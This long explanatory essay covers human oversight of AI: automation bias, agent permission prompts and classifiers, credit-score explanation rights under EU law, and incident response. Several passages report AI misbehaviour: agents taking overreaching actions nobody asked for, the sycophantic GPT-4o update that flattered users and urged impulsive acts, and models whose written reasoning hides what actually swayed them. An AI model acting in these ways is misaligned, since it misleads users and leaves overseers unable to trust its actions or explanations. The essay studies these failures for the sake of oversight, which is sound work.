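Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whether to release people before trial. In a 2019 experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Chen asked participants to decide pretrial cases from a file, with or without such a score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because participants stayed close to it.

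Ben Green has since argued that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. If critics say a risk score is unreliable or unfair, a government can reply that a judge will always make the final decision, and then put the score into use. If judges can't tell which scores are wrong, their oversight makes the system easier to defend without fixing it. Judges may also take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Green proposes that, before adopting a system, agencies show that it is suitable and that people can actually oversee it.

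Green is right that oversight shouldn't count as a reason to approve a system until someone has shown that it works. The experiments suggest that the conditions of review matter a great deal. They don't support the stronger view that people can never do this job, because the results range from 13.6% of dangerous commands to 59.6% of overreaching actions. The replies to Green are attempts to improve these conditions by changing what reviewers look at, how much they review, or how their performance is checked.

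### Better interfaces, lighter workloads and tests for reviewers

A better interface might help the reviewer notice mistakes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which fairness explanations made the decisions people reached with AI fairer. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies that it is hard to give useful help to people judging answers from a system they know is right most of the time.

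Designers also can't tell whether an interface works just by asking its users. Yan's participants used three permission systems and reported similarly high levels of control over all of them, even though one blocked much less overreach than the others. One modest improvement is to make refusing a recommendation take no more clicks than accepting it, because people correct fewer errors when correcting takes extra work. If the bank makes an officer write a paragraph whenever she disagrees, she will probably disagree less often.

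Workload limits deal with a different cause. The testers in Anthropic's study did worst after a long run of requests, so a bank could cap the number of assessments per officer or rotate people between review and other work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the reviewer's job an overlooked part of oversight, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Limiting workload is expensive, because the bank may have bought the system to employ fewer officers.

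Testing the reviewers is the most direct answer to Green, because it produces the evidence he wants. The bank could mix old applications into an officer's queue, some with the right recommendation and some with a wrong one, and count how many of each she overturns. These counts would give the bank *d* and *f*. If she overturned 30 of 100 planted errors, the 30% estimate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. Anthropic's experiment worked similarly, with a single planted command per person.

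The test is weaker in lending because a bank knows whether its past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Its test cases will therefore be better at showing whether an officer catches bad loans than whether she spots good applicants who were wrongly refused, and those applicants need her most. Some of them may ask for a review themselves, but the bank can't rely on their requests to reveal a pattern of wrongful refusals.

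If the numbers show that review causes more harm than it prevents, the bank should change the review or limit it to the cases where it helps. Keeping it only for appearances would be the problem Green describes.

### Why agents ask so often

A chatbot gives a user one answer to check, but an agent booking a business trip might need separate permission to search old emails, read a calendar, compare flights, pay for one and send the itinerary to a colleague. According to Anthropic, permission requests can require a software developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said that approving everything defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

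The requests can also be hard to judge. A programmer might see a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't give enough information for a sensible decision.

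Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves too favorably in surveys, so the real figures are probably worse.

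Anthropic's usage data fits that suspicion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting a task. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and there is only one to read. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* explains that its Plan Mode was a response to people no longer paying attention to repeated requests, and that users can still intervene once the work has started.

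Many users no longer approve each step, and instead supervise the agent as it works or check the result afterwards. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission requests switched off. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52.3% review the result at the end. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026) also reports that long-standing users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often.

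Checking an AI agent's actions only after it has taken them is reasonable for a programmer who keeps backups and can undo a bad edit. It is much less reasonable when the agent could delete the backups or send a customer's details to the wrong person, because the harm would be done before anyone checked.

### Fewer requests

The simplest way to reduce the number of approval requests is to let users set rules in advance. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Requests fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. After statistical adjustment, the rules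 blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than asking about every action.

The comparison of approval rates isn't quite fair, because anyone who strongly disliked an action could have set it to "never" and so would not have seen the request. The drop in overall protection doesn't have that problem. Participants had fewer requests to consider and still let more through, perhaps because they felt they had already dealt with the risk by making a rule.

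Anthropic has replaced most approval requests in Claude Code with a classifier. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used this "auto mode" by default. The classifier lets ordinary commands run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving commands by hand.

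The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, 13.6% of whom caught them. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, so the test gives *d* but not *f*. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

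The evidence for auto mode is fairly strong for routine commands, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in the result. With manual approval, the developer built in a pause so that the customer could judge whether a command should run. Auto mode shifts most of that judgement to the developer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Approval gates in Microsoft's Copilot products

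Microsoft still has a person approve an agent's actions, but less often. It uses approval gates, which are points where the agent must stop and get permission before doing something sensitive or irreversible. If an agent takes sixty steps to organise a meeting and only three send an invitation or change a file, the user gets three requests instead of sixty. Each of the three is also more likely to matter, which is the same reason the bank did better by reviewing only its uncertain cases.

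Copilot Cowork's approval step is a gate of this kind, and the agent also shows its actions in the conversation. Browse with Copilot, which carries out tasks on websites, relies more on supervision. According to Microsoft, users can watch what it is doing in real time and can interrupt it or take over. Microsoft also gives its customers' administrators tools to set which actions need approval, read the logs, and block or delete an agent, but the customer has to find people to use them. A small firm that leaves every setting at its default gets no oversight from these tools.

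The gates work only if the software correctly identifies which actions are sensitive. Yan tested a classifier that sorted agents' tools into categories from their descriptions. When he simulated a rule that blocked a category, the classifier missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it. Microsoft's products may well do better, but any such system will let some risky actions through without a request for approval.

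Cowork's exception for actions that the user has already authorised is also risky. It avoids pointless questions, since someone who says "send this to Maria" doesn't want to be asked whether to send it. But "reply to everyone who is waiting for me" could cover thirty emails that the user has never read, so what the agent is allowed to do could easily differ from what the user intended. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish the two. They also recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone.

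Some actions are too dangerous to allow just because a tired person might approve them. Auto mode's classifier is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that has to switch modes or run the command personally. A bank whose agent only needs to prepare payments can get much of the same protection more simply, by not giving the agent permission to send them.

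## How people learn of, understand and contest an outcome

A loan officer who checks scores all day will let some mistakes through. The applicant then has the best reason to look for them, and she may know things the bank doesn't, such as whether a debt on her record is hers. Before she can use that knowledge, she has to find out that a system scored her and learn the reasons for the score. Then she has to get somebody to look again and, if she was right, to repair the damage.

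A German woman whom the courts call OQ has gone through most of the steps of learning of, understanding and contesting a credit decision. In July 2018 she asked TeamBank for a loan of €5,000, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The bank obtained her score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency with records on 67.9 million people. The score was 85.96%, which counted as "significantly increased to high risk", and TeamBank turned her down. SCHUFA's files showed no missed payments.

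SCHUFA had built a scoring model specifically for this type of loan, using TeamBank's history of defaults, so SCHUFA was in the developer's position and TeamBank, the lender, was in the deployer's. The model was a statistical scorecard, much simpler than a language model, but TeamBank still couldn't explain it.

| Step | What the lender has to do | What it may need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
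| Being told | Tell the applicant that a system helped to judge her | Notice that the product contains such a system, and what it does |
| Getting reasons | Say what counted against her | Which inputs mattered, or a way to rerun the model with different ones |
| Reconsideration | Have someone with authority look again | Known weaknesses, and a new score if the data was wrong |
| Remedy | Change the decision and correct its own records | Correction of the developer's records, or of the model |

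### Being told that AI was used

The newest rule on notifying people is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers systems that talk to people, generate content, or analyse emotions or biometric features. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the article applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July, set out which duties fall on providers and which on deployers. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) summarises them. The provider of a chatbot must design it to tell people that it is AI, unless the context leaves "almost no doubt". An agent that contacts people must also disclose whom it is acting for. Deployers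 must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deepfakes. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

If OQ applied today through a chatbot on the bank's website, Article 50 would require the chatbot to disclose that it was an AI. The score would matter more to her, but Article 50 wouldn't require anyone to tell her about it, because a scoring model doesn't interact with applicants.

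The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to tell people, when it collects their data, about decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act's postponed duty to inform applicants will also cover high-risk systems that only help a person decide.

A bank can give this notice only if it knows whether the software it bought uses a model. A supplier could add a model to ordinary lending software in an update without telling the bank, and the bank's standard letter would then be wrong even though no one had lied.

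### SCHUFA and TeamBank

OQ at least knew to ask SCHUFA, which gave her the score and a general outline of its methods. It refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, but TeamBank, the customer that decided in OQ's case, didn't have the calculation.

Her case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards. For contracts and consent, these must include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest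 the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, had argued that it was only preparing for somebody else's decision. The court reasoned that if SCHUFA were right, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, which had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one, because it generally wouldn't have the information.

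The court responded sensibly to a problem that the division of labour had created. It placed the duty on the company that had the knowledge, even though the applicant had never dealt with that company.

The ruling left much open. The court accepted the referring German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes how much of the reasoning depends on that finding. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, asks when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. The applicant would struggle to do so because she can't see how the bank treats other people's scores.

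German courts have mostly taken a broad view of when a score is decisive, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. In March 2025, a court in Bamberg held that a score can be decisive without being the only reason for a refusal. It inferred that the score was decisive from banks' letters and from how businesses used it. In OQ's own case, TeamBank argued that it also considered income and existing debts, but the court in Wiesbaden was not persuaded because the bank requested the special score for every application.

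Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has held that a person can demand the logic behind a score only if there was an actual Article 22 decision. It isn't enough that the score might harm her.

A loan officer's review can affect an applicant's legal rights as well as the lending decision. If the officer really weighs each case, the decision is no longer "solely automated" and the applicant loses the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR, which is reasonable if the officer judges cases well. But reviewers tend to defer to the system, and a bank could present a reviewer who does so as the real decision-maker. The applicant would then have neither careful human judgement nor the rights meant to make up for its absence.

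The law firm Michalsons explains that the CJEU also left the German court to decide whether German law authorised this kind of scoring. German legislators have since written a new provision, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. It was due to provide the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring from November 2026, according to the consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026).

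Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions, but it may change. In 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the prohibition with a looser rule, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) opposed the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped the idea. The proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July.

### How much explanation a company owes

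Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) notes that the SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much the company has to explain. The court addressed that question in the case of CK, an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal baffling. In 2019 an Austrian court held that she was entitled to more information, but the company sent nothing further. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that she already had enough.

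Back in court, an expert proposed that the company hand over its formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. In February 2025, the CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in language they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a company can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain.

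The CJEU's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result. If the company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give that part to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National laws can't automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

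Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes about when and how companies should submit their secrets, and more work for regulators. This is a weakness, because in 2020 the regulator in OQ's case accepted SCHUFA's secrecy argument, and OQ needed another five years to get a court to overrule it.

### A calculation and a reason

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 620 points, and one applicant scores 600. If the lender sent her the whole formula, with a coefficient for each of forty variables, she could check the arithmetic and still not know what to object to.

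An explanation is much more useful when it states the facts used and their effect, such as "We have you down as having moved house three times in two years, which lowered your score by 40 points." The recipient can reply that she moved only once and that the other two addresses belong to someone with the same name. She could also accept the facts but dispute their relevance, because she moved for a better job.

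The CJEU suggested telling an applicant what would have changed the result, which also helps but is easy to do badly. The applicant in this example would have passed with €200 more income a month, an older bank account, or one fewer move on her record. If the lender mentions only her income, she will conclude that she needs a better-paid job, and the wrong addresses will stay on file.

The Wiesbaden court finally ruled in November 2025 and dealt with this fairly well. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must say which of OQ's data it used, whether her neighbourhood affected her score, how the factors rank by influence, and how changes would alter the score. SCHUFA may keep the exact formula and the make-up of its comparison groups secret.

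The distinction also affects what an applicant can get corrected. In *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2025), the Bavarian court LG Landshut held that a score is a value judgement, so it can't be "incorrect" and the agency has no duty to correct it. An applicant who is told only her score can therefore contest very little. She needs to know about the record behind it, because she can show that a fact such as an address is wrong.

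A lender that runs its own copy of a model can find some of these reasons without the developer's help by changing one fact in the application at a time and scoring it again. TeamBank received only a finished score, so it depended on SCHUFA for the reasons.

### Is Article 86 in force?

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to have the deployer explain what role the system played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it should apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision, which is where Article 22 of the GDPR is weakest.

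It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. In the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 are in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and isn't listed as postponed, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article defining those has been postponed. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the end of 2027. An applicant could reply that legislators would have listed Article 86 if they had meant to postpone it. I would not expect a bank to volunteer an explanation while it can still make that argument.

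The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and AlgoSoc, a research programme, argues that it may have little practical effect given the GDPR. It obliges only the deployer, who may not know why the model produced its answer. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for explanations under Article 86 to be good enough for people to challenge a decision, but a deployer such as a bank can't meet that standard if it never received the necessary information.

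### American notices

For decades, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal, and it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

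If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. Employers who use background reports have to give applicants a copy before rejecting them, but employers don't have to give reasons for most other job rejections.

The American system would have saved OQ a lot of time, since she would have received reasons without having to show that the decision was automated. But a lender may give a reason as short as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted. The applicant also has no general right to make the lender reconsider, whereas Article 22 provides that right where it applies.

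### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns people who use a system rather than people it is used to judge. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see how the model worked were better at predicting a simple model's estimates, but worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

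That supports the CJEU's view that a formula is a poor explanation. It is less relevant to an applicant reading a letter about herself, because she only has to judge whether she really moved house three times, not whether the model is sound in general. Explanations that name a checkable fact probably help her more than they help the loan officer, though there is little direct evidence of this.

Language models create a new problem because they can write a convincing reason for a decision even when that reason played no part in it. A bank that used one to assess applications might ask it to explain each refusal and paste the answer into a letter. In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions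 with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may explain their decisions more accurately. But the experiment shows why a bank shouldn't rely on a model's explanation of its own decision. If an applicant's postcode was the deciding factor, the bank might cite her income in its letter instead, and she would spend her appeal proving her income. A better test is to change the postcode and run the application again several times, because the answers vary.

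### Getting someone to look again

Article 22 requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation responsible for the processing. This is awkward when two organisations are involved. Staff at SCHUFA can correct an address and produce a new score, but only TeamBank can grant the loan, and its staff may not know why the score was low. An applicant who persuades only one of the two organisations may still be refused.

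The lender is the better place to start, because it can change the outcome. It would need a contract requiring the agency to answer questions about a disputed score within, say, a week. The second reviewer should read the applicant's objection before seeing the system's original recommendation, or she may simply agree with it.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives an applicant the right to an explanation of a bank's decision, but not the right to have it reconsidered. To seek a change, she has to use the GDPR, consumer law or the bank's own complaints process.

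### Why a high reversal rate proves little

Companies and regulators like to quote the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Half of them learn that a system was involved and that they can object. Of those 500, 10% appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed:

50% × 10% × 80% = 4%

The lender has corrected 40 of its 1,000 mistakes, leaving 960 wrongly refused people without a loan. It could still truthfully report that its reviewers side with wrongly refused applicants in four out of five of the cases they review.

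Perfect reviewers would raise the share of mistakes corrected from 4% to only 5%. Telling everyone would raise it to 8%, and getting 30% of informed people to appeal instead of 10% would raise it to 12%. A lender that wants to correct more mistakes should therefore look first at why people don't appeal.

Published reversal rates are harder to interpret than the 80% in this example, because some people who appeal were rightly refused. A high rate may mean that the original decisions were bad, that only people with strong cases appealed, or that the reviewers were generous.

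Some of the best figures come from American health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, published them in January 2025 in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance, mostly for older people, and often require approval before treatment. The figures cover all decisions on these approvals, whether or not the insurer used AI. They can be compared with the account bans that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026.

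| | Medicare Advantage denials, 2023 | Anthropic account bans, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions against someone | 3.2 million | 11.4 million |
| Share appealed | 11.7% | About 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 81.7% | About 11% |
| Share of all decisions reversed | About 9.6% | About 0.4% |

More than four in five insurance appeals succeeded, but fewer than one in ten denials was reversed because most were never appealed. Patients are supposed to receive written notice of a denial, so not knowing about the decision can't explain most of the missing appeals. Some patients had no case, some were too ill to appeal, and some doctors will have chosen another treatment. Nobody knows how many of the unchallenged denials were also wrong.

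The comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's decisions were more accurate, because someone who loses one of fifty accounts he opened to send spam has much less reason to appeal than a patient who needs an operation.

### What people get if they win

In November 2025, more than seven years after TeamBank refused the loan, the Wiesbaden court ruled in OQ's favour. It ordered the regulator to act against SCHUFA but let the regulator choose the measures, and it allowed an appeal. The case was about access to her data, so the court did not consider whether TeamBank should have lent her the money.

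A court in Bremen awarded €1,000 in compensation to a man who couldn't rent a home or get insurance because of his SCHUFA score, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. The Landshut court was stricter with a claimant who complained that a company had passed her data to SCHUFA. It held that she couldn't base her claim on a "feeling of loss of control".

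*Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a manual on the Austrian social ministry's website, points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. But few people would spend seven years in litigation over a €5,000 loan. For most applicants, the only useful remedy is a quick correction and a new decision while they still need the money.

### Banned users and people with no account

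When an AI company bans a user, the same company makes the rules, holds the evidence and decides the appeal. The user avoids OQ's problem of two companies each saying the other was responsible, but nobody outside the company reviews the case unless the user goes to court or a regulator.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms take some disputes to an independent body. But it defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and a private conversation with Claude doesn't obviously qualify. Article 22 of the GDPR might help a banned user if software alone imposed the ban and the loss was serious enough, such as when the user's work depended on the account.

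A ban can also affect people who did nothing wrong and cannot appeal it themselves. If OpenAI suspended Penda's account, Penda's clinicians would lose AI Consult, and only Penda, as the account holder, could appeal.

People entirely outside the chain are worse off. OQ wasn't SCHUFA's customer, but SCHUFA held a file on her, so she could request information under the GDPR. Someone who loses her savings to an AI-written phishing email has no file to request and no decision to contest. She probably doesn't know that a model wrote the email, let alone which one. She can go to her bank and the police, but AI companies' appeals forms aren't meant for her. A person who appears in a deepfake may at least know that it exists. The AI Act's Article 50 requires whoever used the AI system to label the deepfake, which warns viewers but doesn't get it taken down.

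### Building systems that people can challenge

Some researchers think appeals work badly because companies add them after everything else is finished. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier proposals and combines them into a framework that includes explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outside groups scrutinise the system. It also proposes that people be able to challenge a system while it is being developed.

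For a lender, much of this is ordinary record-keeping. It would save the exact data and model version behind each decision so it could rerun the case. The refusal letter would list the facts that counted most, with a link for correcting each one. A confirmed correction would trigger a new score automatically, and a person would handle disputes that correcting a fact couldn't resolve. The lender would also need the developer to keep old versions available, or to keep enough information to reproduce their results, and should put that in the contract from the start.

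SCHUFA has gone further by simplifying the score itself. In April 2025 it announced a new score that uses 12 criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, and published the points for each so that people can calculate their own score. This is probably the best way to let people contest a score when a simple model predicts well enough. A bank that uses a large language model can't do this, because the model has no short list of points to publish.

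The most obvious objection to having people review disputes is cost. SCHUFA handles about 320,000 credit inquiries a day. If 1% of them led to a dispute that took someone 20 minutes, SCHUFA would need more than 130 full-time reviewers. Automatic corrections would reduce that number, and a company that can't afford to examine its mistakes may have cut its spending too far by automating. Still, lenders would pass some of the cost on to borrowers.

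Another worry is that people will game a system they understand. How serious this is depends on the criterion. If applicants start paying bills on time because they learn it improves their score, the lender gets what it wanted. If they learn that an old bank account earns points, they may keep one open that they never use, and the score will become less informative. Fraud detection and account bans are harder cases, because an abuser can learn from a precise explanation what to change next time. A company can reasonably tell a banned user which rule he broke and when, but withhold the signal it used to detect the violation, provided an independent reviewer can see that signal.

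The trade secrets objection is weaker than companies have suggested. The CJEU's procedure lets a regulator or court examine the secret material without giving it to competitors, and most applicants have no use for a formula. In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court found no plausible reason for SCHUFA to withhold a detailed explanation of an old score when it was about to publish the workings of the new one.

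## How incidents are found, reported and corrected

A lender can correct one applicant's record on appeal without learning how many other people the same fault has affected. To find out, the lender has to treat the complaint as a possible incident, an event in which an AI system in use leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Somebody then has to stop the fault, trace its cause, tell the people affected and repair whatever went wrong.

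### From a signal to a fix

Suppose Penda's clinicians notice that AI Consult no longer warns them about a dangerous combination of drugs. Penda's quality staff can judge how serious this is, switch the tool off in all 16 clinics the same afternoon, and check whether someone changed the prompt. If nobody did, the cause may be a change in the model, which only OpenAI can investigate. But OpenAI can't warn the patients, because it doesn't know who they are.

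| Step | Who can usually do it | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a signal | Users, the deployer's staff, the developer's monitoring team, outside researchers | A view of other deployers or of the effects on people |
| Judge how serious it is | The team that receives the report | Knowledge of the setting, or of how many products have the fault |
| Contain it | The deployer can switch off its product; the developer can close an account or restore an older model | Control over copies that run elsewhere |
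| Trace the cause | The application builder for prompts and data; the developer for training | The other company's records |
| Tell people and authorities | The deployer knows its customers; the law may name who reports | Contact details, or a clear rule on when to report |
| Fix it | The developer changes the model, the builder changes the product, and the responsible-use team changes the rules | A way to make others adopt the fix |

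The steps don't have to follow this order. A hospital should stop a drug pump that is giving overdoses, even if no one knows the cause yet.

### Microsoft's 13 playbooks

In 2025, Microsoft formalised incident response playbooks on 13 topics. Its Security Response Center, product groups and legal teams follow them during an AI incident, and practise with drills and tabletop exercises, in which they talk through an imagined incident. This should prevent arguments later, for example when engineers want to restart a service and lawyers want to preserve the evidence.

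The Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions that year and escalated more than 600 of them, about one in 18, to full AI safety or security cases. According to Microsoft, 28% of reported cases turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the Unified Audit Log, the central record of what users and administrators do. Microsoft had recorded the activity in a separate logging system. It analysed more than 90 million security logs to work out which customers the fault might have affected, found no evidence of harm and repaired the audit log. A customer with only the audit log could not have worked out whether it was affected, because the relevant entries were missing.

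A security response centre works best as a reporting channel for people who know it exists, such as security researchers. A patient who followed bad advice from a chatbot probably wouldn't think of writing to one.

Microsoft's Deployer Chapter requires teams that use another company's software to document a response plan and, "where feasible", work with the original developer on faults. Microsoft can't make a supplier respond, so the plan also has to work without the supplier's help.

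### What Articles 72 and 73 require

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as the systems are in use. Deployers may supply some of that data.

Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that leads to:

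- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no more than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

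Deployers must also report serious incidents they identify. Article 26 requires them to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. A bank that finds its scoring product rejecting people because of their ethnic origin therefore can't wait for the vendor to finish investigating before notifying the authorities.

The provider has to investigate and correct the fault. If the investigation would alter the system so that the cause could be obscured, the provider must tell the authorities first. This protects the evidence but could delay the repair. Restoring an earlier version is often a good compromise, because it stops the harm and leaves the faulty version intact for study.

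The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is as uncertain as the one for Article 86, and for the same reason. On a plain reading, they have applied since 2 August 2026, but a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor or report on until December 2027 at the earliest.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The article doesn't specify a number of days.

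### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

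The cause was in the training. OpenAI had added a new signal for scoring the model's answers, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, its automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

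The user trial was a poor check for flattery. Among other things, it measured thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used to train the model, so a flattering model should do well on it.

OpenAI's staff watched early use over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the five-day episode.

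The correction was quick because one company trained the model, ran the service, received the complaints and could replace the model for everyone. The company couldn't have replaced an open-weight model for everyone.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes to the model. The first promise is the most important because the testers had been right, but under the old process their doubts were not enough to stop a launch when the figures were good.

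OpenAI's account explains the fault to the public but doesn't describe any attempt to find people who had acted on bad advice. The company might not have been able to identify them without reading a great many private conversations.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for the "furtherance of violent activities". Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company banned the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that would have met its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

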